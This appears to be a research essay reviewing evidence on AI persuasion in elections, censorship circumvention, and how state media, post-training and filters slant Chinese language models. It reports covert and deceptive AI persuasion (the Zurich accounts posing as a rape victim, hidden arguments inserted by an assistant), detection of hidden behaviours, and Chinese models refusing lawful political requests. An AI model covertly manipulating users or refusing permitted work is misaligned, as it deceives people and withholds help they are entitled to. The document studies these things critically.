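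Suppose that 1.7 per cent of voters reply to a text chatbot, and that only the 10 to 20 per cent of them who stay engaged are open to persuasion. That is 0.17 to 0.34 per cent of the targeted voters. If they move by 21 points, as people did in the overt conversation, the total shift is 0.04 to 0.07 points. A campaign that texted a million voters would gain about 360 to 710 votes.

A provider could also slant its assistant's answers to people who ask for voting advice. If 10 per cent of voters ask an AI assistant for such advice and 40 per cent of those use the same one, that assistant advises 4 per cent of voters. If its advice on an obscure ballot measure moved their support by 21 points, the result would shift by about 0.8 points.

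| Method | Voters reached | Shift among them (pp) | Shift in the electorate (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion, yes-or-no estimate | 40% | 1 | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Stealth persuasion, estimate from the full scale | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Campaign text chatbot | 0.17 to 0.34% | 21 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Slanted voting advice on a ballot measure | 4% | 21 | 0.8 |

Several of these inputs are assumptions. The 40 per cent figure for a single dominant assistant is invented, and applying it means assuming that people use the assistant about as much as the paid participants did. The calculation for voting advice also counts everyone who told pollsters they had used AI to decide, or planned to, as actually asking for advice. The 21-point shift was measured right after a conversation about a subject on which few people had made up their minds. In the American presidential experiment, the share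 intending to vote for Harris rose by only about 2 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot. At that rate the text chatbot would win between 36 and 71 votes per million people. None of the estimates accounts for fading effects, the other side's efforts, or users passing the arguments on to others.

A shift of 0.4 points takes a candidate from 49.8 to 50.2 per cent, so it can decide a two-way contest with a margin below 0.8 points. A company could not count on such a small effect to win a particular election, but if it favoured the same party everywhere, it could expect to change some close results.

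### Why election results settle little

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked, it would have shown up in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 per cent of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and the campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements had not been very effective.

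This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out the effects estimated above. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls can also be wrong for many other reasons, such as who agrees to answer them, and a four-point error is more than 50 times the largest effect expected from the text chatbots. An advertisement that had been running for weeks also might not produce a late swing, because the polls would already include most of the people it had persuaded.

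The money also went mainly to AI-generated advertisements rather than assistants. An advertisement cannot answer a voter's objections or produce 20 claims on request, and the experiments give no reason to expect an AI-generated one to persuade better than one made by a film crew. The advertisements' failure is therefore little evidence about how well assistants persuade, and a Republican victory would also have been poor evidence that AI persuasion works.

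### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments have also tried to use AI to influence opinion. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT, including ones run from Russia, China and Iran. Its first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that even motivated and unscrupulous users of AI fail to persuade people.

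The inference is weaker than it looks. OpenAI can report only on the operations it catches, and clumsy ones may be easier to catch. The first report is more than two years old, so it describes much weaker models than today's. An anonymous social media account also must win the attention of strangers who have no reason to trust it, whereas people come to their assistant with questions and often expect it to be impartial.

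An experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them, shows how much the audience matters. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026) recounts how researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o, which seem to have changed more minds than 98 per cent of human users did. In OpenAI's tests, raters had placed the same model's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

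The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. Its participants had asked for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention. But the study is one of very few tests of AI persuasion outside the laboratory in which the AI was free to deceive, as a hostile government's AI would be. It suggests that covert AI persuasion can work well on people who are willing to listen.

### Reasons the effect could grow

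The sceptics agree that AI can be persuasive and doubt only that people will listen. Simon adds that established views are hard to change, and expects both obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Linch estimates that AI's skill at persuasion, broadly defined to include deception and building relationships, is between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but also thinks that ethical and practical constraints stop researchers from finding out what the models can do.

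Velez and colleagues say their experiment may have overstated stealth persuasion because they chose an unfamiliar issue, paid people to talk and added features that created openings for hidden arguments. Such arguments should have even less effect on a polarising subject. But they say the design may also have understated the effect. For example, participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the hidden arguments began, while many people have used theirs for years. Participants who trusted the assistant beforehand shifted their views by 0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the rest. This is consistent with trust making people easier to persuade, but the difference could easily be chance.

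The instruction was also deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade. In the experiments on overt persuasion, such training added little to companies' finished models, and it would not by itself create more opportunities to persuade. A provider might gain more by training an assistant to favour one side across many subjects, or by steering its web searches toward sources that support that side. Nobody has tested either method on ordinary users for months at a time. The researchers also cancelled a four-week follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small, so it is unknown how long that effect lasts.

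Claude had more users during the 2026 midterms than in any previous American election, according to Anthropic, and the audience for political answers will grow if people rely on assistants for more of their decisions. A larger audience would also make it easier for whoever controls an assistant to get people's attention, but it wouldn't help a campaign that has to send unwanted texts.

Getting citizens' attention may be the easiest part of persuasion for a government, because it can make one assistant the default in schools, offices and public services. Citizens will then ask it about their pensions and clinics without any campaign to attract them. On the evidence so far, the government would achieve little by adding slogans to unrelated answers, such as recipes. It would probably gain more from one-sided answers to questions people already ask, as in the pilot on social media.

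## What happens when censored people get uncensored information

Even a government that slants its own assistant has to worry about citizens who find a source it does not control. Researchers have studied this with older technology, from television broadcasts to tools that get around internet blocks. People who read or watched uncensored news usually came to think less of their government. But many people with access never looked for it, and some accurate information about the outside world made a government more popular.

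### Free access and little interest

In 2015 Chen and Yang began testing whether Chinese students would read censored news if they had free access to it. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates from two universities in Beijing, one of them among the most elite and liberal in the country, for what they described as a study of students' beliefs in an age of globalisation. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool for getting around China's internet blocks. They gave a random two thirds of the other 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, which normally cost $25 a month. They also encouraged two thirds of the 1,476, drawn separately at random, to read foreign news for the first four months. Of the original recruits, 1,372 completed the final survey in April 2017, and Chen and Yang published the results in the *American Economic Review* in 2019.

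Only 53 per cent of the students who received the tool without encouragement ever activated it, despite six reminders. The others were not simply ignoring their messages, because 86 per cent of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service at the same time activated it within a week. Active users of the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, roughly half of that on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news, and they did not spend more time on foreign sites when politically sensitive news broke.

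The encouragement came in two phases. For two months, newsletters introduced blocked news sites and explained that these often covered sensitive events differently from the Chinese media, but this had almost no effect. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had both the tool and the encouragement began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

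Most of this interest outlasted the payments. For the remaining 14 months, students in this group who had activated the tool spent more than five times as long on the site as students who had the tool but no encouragement, a difference of 4.4 minutes a week. The newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged about 13 minutes a week. The encouraged students' reading more than doubled in the week when the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies, became news. When the free subscription ran out, 23 per cent of the group paid to renew it, and 52 per cent expected to keep using some tool of this kind.

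Fear does not seem to explain the initial lack of interest. The students knew that the service logged their browsing, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it to visit a pornographic site at least once. Reading about politics could be more dangerous than looking at pornography, but a few dollars would hardly have persuaded frightened students to keep reading for another year. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated what foreign news could tell them. At the start, students without a tool expected less of a foreign newspaper than existing users did, when asked how much it would add to a story they had already read in the Chinese press. Students who spent a few months reading one changed their minds.

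In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look." But the newsletters told students where to look, and hardly any of them did. Students seem to have had to read the news for a while before they thought it was worth reading.

### What the readers came to believe

By the end, students who had both the tool and the encouragement held different views on a wide range of subjects. The table compares them with the other students in the experiment.

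| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Questions about censored news answered correctly (out of 7) | +0.9 |
| Trust in the central government (0 to 10) | −1.6 |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic performance (0 to 10) | −1.3 |
| Satisfaction with its political performance (0 to 10) | −1.3 |
| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | −0.9 pp |
| Discussing politics with other students (scale of 10) | +0.7 |
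| Planning to apply to graduate schools abroad | +13.5 pp |
| Taking part in protests or voting in local elections | No detectable change |

They were also more likely to say that China's political system needed fundamental change. That is closer to a judgement about the regime's right to rule than anything the large chatbot experiments measured.

The fall in trust equals about 16 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than the 13 points by which a single conversation with AI shifted British adults' views. Most of the British shift had disappeared within a year, whereas the students' views were still different after 18 months, presumably because they had kept reading. At the rates Chen and Yang recorded, a typical reader spent only about six hours on the *New York Times* over the whole experiment. These are intent-to-treat effects, and only 47 per cent of the group regularly followed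 foreign news, so the effect on those who did may have been about twice as large. But the final survey took place just after the free subscription expired, so it cannot show whether the new views would last once the students stopped reading.

To check whether students might be telling them what they seemed to want to hear, Chen and Yang also sent the encouragement to students who did not have the tool. Those students' views barely changed. Fear did not distort the answers much either. In the first survey, 69 per cent of students openly said they did not completely trust the central government, and the estimate of the true share from a list experiment was 70 per cent. The gap between open answers and list-experiment estimates was much larger when Carter and colleagues asked about support for Xi Jinping in 2020, perhaps because a lack of complete trust is a mild thing to admit.

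The readers knew more about censored events, but their forecasts did not all become more accurate. The Shanghai stock index ended 2017 at 3,307, while the readers had expected about 3,046 and the other students about 3,363. The readers also raised their forecasts of American growth, which were already too high. One explanation is that the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* is useful to Chinese readers largely because it prints what their own papers leave out, most of which is unflattering to China. Someone who adds such a source to censored news learns true things but can still end up too pessimistic about China.

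The students' behaviour after their views changed fits the theory that people hesitate to oppose a government alone. They talked about politics more and made plans to leave China, neither of which requires a crowd, but they did not protest more. This is weak evidence, since protests are rare in Beijing and fewer than 5 per cent of the students had ever joined one. If newly dissatisfied people emigrate, the government may even become more secure.

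The tool and encouragement increased knowledge most among students from rural or inland areas and from poorer families without political connections. Students who already had a tool before the experiment came from richer and better-connected families, much like the informed elite in Guriev and Treisman's model of dictatorship. These findings suggest that the people least likely to seek outside news learn the most from it.

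### How little of the news spread

Beijing students usually live four to a room, so Chen and Yang could test whether students who read foreign news informed their roommates. If one student followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate without access was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Bigger stories, such as the Panama Papers, spread further. Among students without the tool, 56 per cent of those with no roommate who had both the tool and the encouragement answered a question about the Panama Papers correctly, compared with 78 per cent of those with one such roommate.

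An earlier study of Harvard undergraduates found that politically neutral information spread at a similar rate, about 10 per cent, so the low average need not reflect fear. Chen and Yang point to more ordinary obstacles. People who have not heard about an event cannot ask about it, and the readers wrongly assumed that other students were as well informed as they were. Chinese messaging services also filter sensitive topics, so most of the news had to travel by word of mouth. Three quarters of the existing users of the tools had a roommate who also used one, so many of the people they could have told already knew.

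If each informed roommate has a 12.7 per cent chance of passing on news of an event, a student with three informed roommates has only about a one in three chance of hearing it from them. In the earlier worked example, an informed 30 per cent of citizens could bring down the government by convincing slightly more than one in seven of the rest. If everybody lived in a room of four and news spread at the students' average rate, it would reach only about one in nine of the rest, and the government would survive.

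Chen and Yang simulated how many students at the elite university would know about the Panama Papers under different conditions. With the number of users before the experiment, 65 per cent would answer a question about them correctly. The question had two possible answers, so half of those who guessed would be right, which means that about 30 per cent would know the answer. Free access for everyone would raise the share of correct answers by only 3 points, while free access together with four months of encouragement would raise it to 98 per cent.

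The simulation assumes that the government does nothing in response, which is unrealistic if almost every student starts reading the foreign press. But it shows why a government can tolerate leaky censorship. It can survive a large increase in access as long as people aren't in the habit of using that access for news.

### Beliefs about other people

A person deciding whether to criticise a government may care more about what others think than about the facts. In September 2023 China's parliament invited comments on a draft law that would let the police detain people for speech or clothing that harmed "national sentiments". *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) used the consultation for an experiment with 2,122 people across China. Some watched a one-minute clip in favour of the law, some watched one against it, some watched one of each, and a control group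 watched nothing. The clips came from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so even the critical ones had got past the censors. Everyone could then write a comment, which the researchers submitted anonymously to the parliament's website.

In the control group, 11.4 per cent wrote a comment opposing the law and 5.6 per cent wrote one supporting it. The critical clips raised the share writing opposing comments by 6.6 percentage points. The nationalist clips lowered that share by 4.8 points and raised the share writing supportive comments by 4.0 points. The nationalist clips worked better when the speaker was emotional, but the critical ones worked better when the speaker was calm, which is how assistants usually explain things. People who watched one clip from each side behaved like the control group, which supports the idea that opposing messages largely cancel out.

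The clips seem to have worked partly by changing what people thought others believed. Asked to rate how unpatriotic critics of the law were on a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave an average of 5.1 but guessed that others would give 5.7. In a follow-up, Fisman and colleagues showed 536 new people a nationalist clip and then told them the real average. After that, the emotional clip had no more effect on comments than the calm one. The follow-up was small and had no group that watched nothing, so it cannot show that the information cancelled the clip's whole effect. Still, it suggests that a single true figure about public opinion, which an assistant could easily supply, can weaken propaganda.

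These effects probably did not last. Only 16 per cent of participants answered follow-up surveys six and twelve months later. Most of those who did had little or no memory of the videos, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect. The comments were also anonymous and officially invited, and participants wrote them after reading examples of comments that had changed laws. Commenting under these conditions is much easier than criticising the government in front of neighbours.

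### When the truth helps a government

Accurate information about other countries can improve censored people's opinion of their own. In *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society*, Huang (2015) found that Chinese citizens who overestimated living conditions abroad had a lower opinion of China and its government. When Huang corrected their mistakes, their opinion of China improved, so more accurate information about the West helped the Communist Party. UC Merced's *Study* (2015) attributes the mistakes to misinformation in the Chinese media, especially online.

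Many Chinese people overestimate how popular their country is abroad, and Huang later tested the effect of correcting them. According to China Data Lab's *How Information Bubble Drives the Chinese Public’s Views of China’s Global Standing*, young people overestimate it more than others, and people who have been abroad overestimate it less. After learning the real figures, participants were slightly less positive about matters such as trust in the government and whether other countries should copy China's model of governance. According to the University of Pennsylvania's account, two to three weeks later they still overestimated China's popularity, but much less than people who had not seen the figures.

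The two experiments moved opinion in opposite directions because the original mistakes were in opposite directions, as the theory of information and reputation predicts. Neither shows how a real news source would affect opinion, because Huang chose which facts to correct, whereas a newspaper or an assistant supplies many facts at once, some helping the government and some harming it.

The spread of fast mobile internet tests that mixture. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) used Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 to compare government approval across 2,232 regions as 3G networks expanded. On average, approval fell as access grew. It fell more where the state censored newspapers and television but left the internet open, since people there had more to learn online. But approval rose in the few countries with the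 least corruption.

Guriev and colleagues found that when the Panama Papers and other scandals exposed officials, people in regions with 3G came to see their government as more corrupt. As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Information about officials cannot fully explain this pattern, because honest reporting about a corrupt government should help any opposition party. The mobile internet probably also gave populists a better way to reach voters.

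Approval did not fall where the state censored the internet, even as 3G expanded (Zhuravskaya, quoted in The Moscow Times, 2020). The simplest explanation is that people there found little online that they did not already know. They may also have been more careful about what they told Gallup. Because 3G networks are not built at random, some of the differences between regions may have other causes, such as economic growth.

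### Entertainment and news

Outside media can also make a dictatorship more popular without telling people anything good about it. During the Cold War, most East Germans could watch West German television, which covered East German politics critically. Many scholars assumed it had undermined the communist government. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested this with a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted in the winter before the Berlin Wall fell.

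A direct comparison of viewers and non-viewers of West German television showed almost no difference in support for the regime. But people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch, which would hide a positive effect of watching. Kern and Hainmueller therefore relied on the fact that the signal hardly reached the district of Dresden, in the south-east. About 98 per cent of respondents in the other seven districts watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with about 32 per cent in Dresden.

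Kern and Hainmueller compared the regions and then adjusted for that gap of 66 percentage points in viewing. For example, people outside Dresden felt about 0.14 points more attached to East Germany on a four-point scale. If television caused the whole difference, its effect on people who watched only because they could was 0.14/0.66, or about 0.2 points. With controls for age, sex and parents' occupations, the estimates for three measures of support ranged from 0.19 to 0.26 points, which they describe as an increase of 11 to 15 per cent. For one of the three, respondents were asked whether the state exercised political power in ways consistent with their own views, which is close to a question about legitimacy.

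The best explanation is that West German television was entertaining. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and other surveys showed that people watched television mainly to be entertained. In Kern and Hainmueller's data, access to Western channels raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. There was some sign that the channels also made West Germany look less attractive, but the effect could have been chance.

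People's behaviour was consistent with this. Within the Dresden district, applications to leave the country permanently were more than twice as common in counties without West German television as in counties with it. Residents of one town, Weissenberg, illegally installed a satellite dish, and local officials reported that every application to leave had since been withdrawn. In August 1988 the Politburo legalised almost all private dishes.

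The method depends on Dresden being like the other districts in every respect except its television signal. Dresden was similar in income, housing and how people had voted in 1946, and the researchers found the same effect when they used Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception, in its place. But the districts may have differed in ways the researchers did not check, and the surveys left out older people. The extra support did not save the regime, which collapsed within a year. West German television may have had a different effect in the autumn of 1989, when its news showed East Germans how many others were protesting.

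In Russia, political news mattered more than outside entertainment. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares voting in the 1999 parliamentary election between places that could and could not receive an independent television channel. The channel reduced the pro-government party's vote, and Chen and Yang give its persuasion rate as 65 per cent. A persuasion rate is the share of people who change their position among those who received a message and did not already agree with it. Chen and Yang calculate a median rate of 45 per cent for their students and cite 3 to 8 per cent for Fox News in the United States, where viewers had many other sources.

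These rates are less precise than they look, because researchers have to estimate how many people received the message and how many were open to it. Places that could receive the independent channel may also have differed politically from places that could not. The contrast with East Germany still makes sense, because Russian voters saw political news shortly before an election and could act on it privately, whereas most East Germans were watching films and shows and had no free election coming up.

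The Beijing students who got the tool without encouragement behaved more like the East Germans. They used the open internet for search, videos and social media, but not for news.

### Gradual and sudden censorship

People rarely miss a source they have never used, but they may go to some trouble to recover one they use every day. Hobbs and Roberts (2016), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, compared behaviour before and after China's government blocked Instagram in September 2014. According to Chen and Yang's summary, demand for tools to get around censorship jumped after the block. People who had wanted only to see their friends' photographs then used the tools to visit other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time.

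Some of the jump may have come from people seeking news of the large protests that began in Hong Kong that same month. The people who responded were also unusually willing to find and install a tool. But Chen and Yang saw a similar reaction on a smaller scale. In April 2016, the government blocked the website of *The Economist* after it criticised China's leaders. Students in the experiment who noticed the block spent more time reading the magazine.

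This helps explain why China usually makes foreign sites inconvenient, but not impossible, to reach. At the time of the experiment, more than a dozen tools for reaching blocked sites were available, some free, and no law explicitly regulated their use. The government could have disrupted them far more than it did. It shut down some services during the annual session of the People's Congress but left them alone for most of the year, probably because many businesses needed them. Even so, only an estimated 1 to 8 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

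A government that wants to keep a foreign assistant out would therefore do better to block it before people depend on it. People who have never used the assistant won't miss it, but those who use it every day for work have a nonpolitical reason to get around the block, and may then come across political information by accident.

### What an uncensored assistant could change

None of these studies gave people under censorship an uncensored assistant. Chen and Yang's design would suit such an experiment well. One group could receive free access to a foreign assistant, and another could receive the same access plus small payments for asking it about the news. Without that evidence, researchers have to infer the effect from how an assistant differs from a newspaper or an open internet connection.

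The most obvious difference is that an assistant saves effort, though this advantage is probably smaller than it sounds. Users can ask in any major language and do not need to know which newspaper to trust or where to find it. But Chen and Yang's newsletters also directed students to a free newspaper in Chinese, and the students ignored it until someone paid them to read it.

An assistant's bigger advantage is that people already think it is worth using. The students had no reason to open a foreign newspaper until they learned what it offered, but someone who relies on an assistant for programming or English essays will open it anyway. They may also carry over some of their trust from those tasks.

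An uncensored assistant can also tell people things they did not know to ask about. The roommates never asked about censored events because they had never heard of them. But if a student asks the assistant why a grandfather's schooling stopped in 1966, a good answer will explain the Cultural Revolution, including parts that Chinese textbooks leave out. The student would not have got that explanation from a newspaper that day or from a roommate.

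How often this would happen depends on what people ask. At the rate Anthropic found among American users, someone who had 500 conversations a year would touch on politics in about 29 of them, and many of those would concern matters such as government services. Even the assistant in the stealth experiment, which was instructed to bring up basic income, rarely had an opportunity to do so. An assistant without such instructions would bring up censored subjects less often unless its users were curious about them. A few mentions a year would probably have much less effect than the regular reading that changed the students' minds, although people may remember a fact more easily when it answers their own question than when they see it in a headline. Someone is also even less likely to tell a roommate what an assistant privately said about their grandfather than to pass on a news story.

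Much also depends on which assistant people choose. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports interviews from early 2025 with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and their reasons were rarely technical. Some took pride in Chinese technology, and a teacher said that choosing Doubao felt like "supporting our own team". Others wanted their data to stay in China. An office worker said she could seek legal protection if a Chinese company leaked her data, but would have no idea whom to call about a leak in the United States.

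Some of them changed assistants when the subject became sensitive. One graduate student normally used DeepSeek because she suspected that ChatGPT's data might go to the American government. But she took complaints about her university to ChatGPT, where the Chinese government would not see them. A lawyer asked a Chinese assistant and ChatGPT about the Chinese government's shortcomings. The Chinese assistant gave stock answers that mentioned no real flaws, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms, so the lawyer trusted ChatGPT more. A university student also thought that Chinese assistants sometimes hid things.

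The interviews covered twenty people in China's richest city, all of whom already used AI regularly, so they cannot show how common this is. But they show that some users know their assistant censors its answers and can use another one. Censorship that users notice seems to push them toward foreign assistants, much as the block on *The Economist* led students to read more of it.

These users describe dividing their questions between foreign and domestic assistants in a way that still favours the government. They open a foreign assistant when they already know a question is sensitive, and the lawyer and the graduate student both knew what they wanted to ask. They take ordinary questions about homework, health or family history to the domestic assistant, and in those conversations an uncensored assistant could have told them something they had never thought to ask about.

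## What state-controlled assistants say

If people take their everyday questions to a domestic assistant, a government has much to gain from controlling the answers. It can do this at three points. The model behind an assistant first learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, so whoever publishes much of that text influences what the model learns. Post-training then teaches the model which requests to answer and how to word the answers. Finally, the company that runs the service can add filters, which are separate programs that inspect questions and answers and block some of them.

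A filter affects only the service that uses it. Post-training changes the model itself, so its effects remain in copies that people download and run in other countries. A government can slant foreign assistants through their training text without help from any AI company, and perhaps without trying.

### State media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this last kind of influence. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print. The researchers collected about 530,000 of these articles, and another 199,000 from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

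| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched 189 million Chinese documents in an open collection of training text | 1.64% shared long passages with the state's articles |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media | The models completed 3 to 10% of the phrases |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on scripted news | Its answers in Chinese became more favourable to the government in almost 80% of comparisons |
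| 4 | Asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English | The Chinese answer was more favourable in 69 to 88% of comparisons |
| 5 | Repeated the fourth study with questions from real users | Same pattern |
| 6 | Compared answers in the local language and in English for 37 other countries | Local-language answers favoured the government more where the press was less free |

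The matching documents made up 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times the share from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of the state's text.

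Only the third study shows that state media in the training text causes more favourable answers, because its researchers changed the text themselves. They trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on little Chinese text, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, and on general Chinese web text. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democratic country. The original model and the copy trained on general web text both answered that it was an autocracy.

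The experiment trained the model on a high concentration of state media late in its training. Commercial models are trained on the same articles mixed with far more text of other kinds, so the effect on them could be smaller. The fourth study tested a commercial model, GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of its answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question to be more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question about half the time, as they would by guessing.

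Switching languages clearly caused that difference, but the study can't show why. People who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to state media. The 37-country study found a correlation, and countries without a free press also differ in other ways, such as how much text exists online in their languages. Waight and colleagues concede that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media best explains all of them. Their argument is convincing for China but less certain for the other countries, where they did not trace the text.

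The percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. The Chinese answer is evasive but hardly propaganda. The commercial models in the published studies are old, but the researchers got the same results with the newest models available when the paper came out. Tang reports that they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. China's scripted articles were propaganda written for newspaper readers, and seem to have reached the models incidentally.

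### Refusals, errors and post-training

Training text does not fully explain how Chinese models behave. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. Many of the questions came from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. The researchers asked most models each question 100 times.

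When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. Error rates differed less clearly between Chinese and American models. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Models invent things when their training text contains little about a subject, so an answer like this may come from gaps left by censorship rather than an instruction to lie.

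The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This suggests that slanted text was not the main cause, because the models had other sources to learn from in English and should have been much more forthcoming. They also refused far less often on 30 milder political questions, which suggests that they were not simply less capable.

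Pan and Xu think that companies' compliance with China's rules for AI services is probably an important cause, but they caution that their study cannot establish this because the Chinese and American models differ in many ways. ChatGLM refused least and was the only Chinese model from before the rules took effect in August 2023, but it also came out of a university, which might explain its low refusal rate equally well.

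*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives more direct evidence about post-training by comparing two versions of a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, one from before it learned to follow instructions and one from after. The researchers adjusted the earlier version until its internal activity matched the later one's on harmless text. The match held on other subjects, but not on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure produced no such gap in Meta's Llama 2. These results are what we would expect if the sensitivity entered during post-training, but they cannot show that Alibaba put it there on purpose.

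### Filters around the finished service

Post-training alone is too unreliable to satisfy a strict censor, because a model may produce a forbidden statement in reply to an innocent question. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) studied the filters that Chinese companies add to their services. In March 2025, it tested five services with 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, trying each of the 240 versions five times.

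| Service | Versions blocked at least once (of 240) |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

All five services could block a question on arrival or block the answer as the model wrote it. Three could also stop after searching the web but before answering. Blocks on questions were very consistent. Four services always refused a question in Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Blocks on answers were erratic, presumably because a model words its answer differently each time. In 349 cases a service blocked its answer to a question at least once in five tries, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of those cases.

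Filters can also be crude, blocking answers with no obvious benefit to the government. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters, not refusals or slanted answers from the model itself, so Doubao's low count does not mean that its answers were unrestricted.

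### From refusal to reframing

The most recent models that Pan and Xu tested date from early 2025, and newer Chinese models seem to refuse less and slant more. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 images, such as one of the man who stood in front of the tanks in 1989, and also asked about some subjects by name. For each response, they recorded separately whether the model refused and whether it advanced the government's official account. They call the latter state-aligned framing, and it can occur in an answer that also contains accurate facts.

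| Qwen model | Released | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

In typical reframed answers, a model called a column of tanks a military parade, or a detention centre in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. Every model, Chinese or not, reframed its answers more often when the question was in Chinese, which is consistent with the findings about training text.

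The rise across the four generations is not statistically significant (p = 0.083), but with only four models it could not have been. Four numbers can fall in 24 orders, two of which are a steady rise or a steady fall, so even a perfect trend has a 2 in 24 probability of arising by chance. A more serious problem is that the models also changed in other ways. The typical answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which leaves more room for an official phrase, and the newest model has a different architecture.

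AI models judged the answers. In a sample, they caught fewer than half of the answers that at least two of three human experts considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher. But the experts often disagreed about which answers were slanted, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the results. The models tested were also small ones that anyone can download, and Alibaba's own service may behave differently.

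However, models still refuse some requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested large recent models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Where the request was set | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
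|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

For example, Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for the same petition in a Chinese city. The task probably explains the difference between this audit and the one with images, since a model that will describe a protest in the government's terms may still refuse to help organise one.

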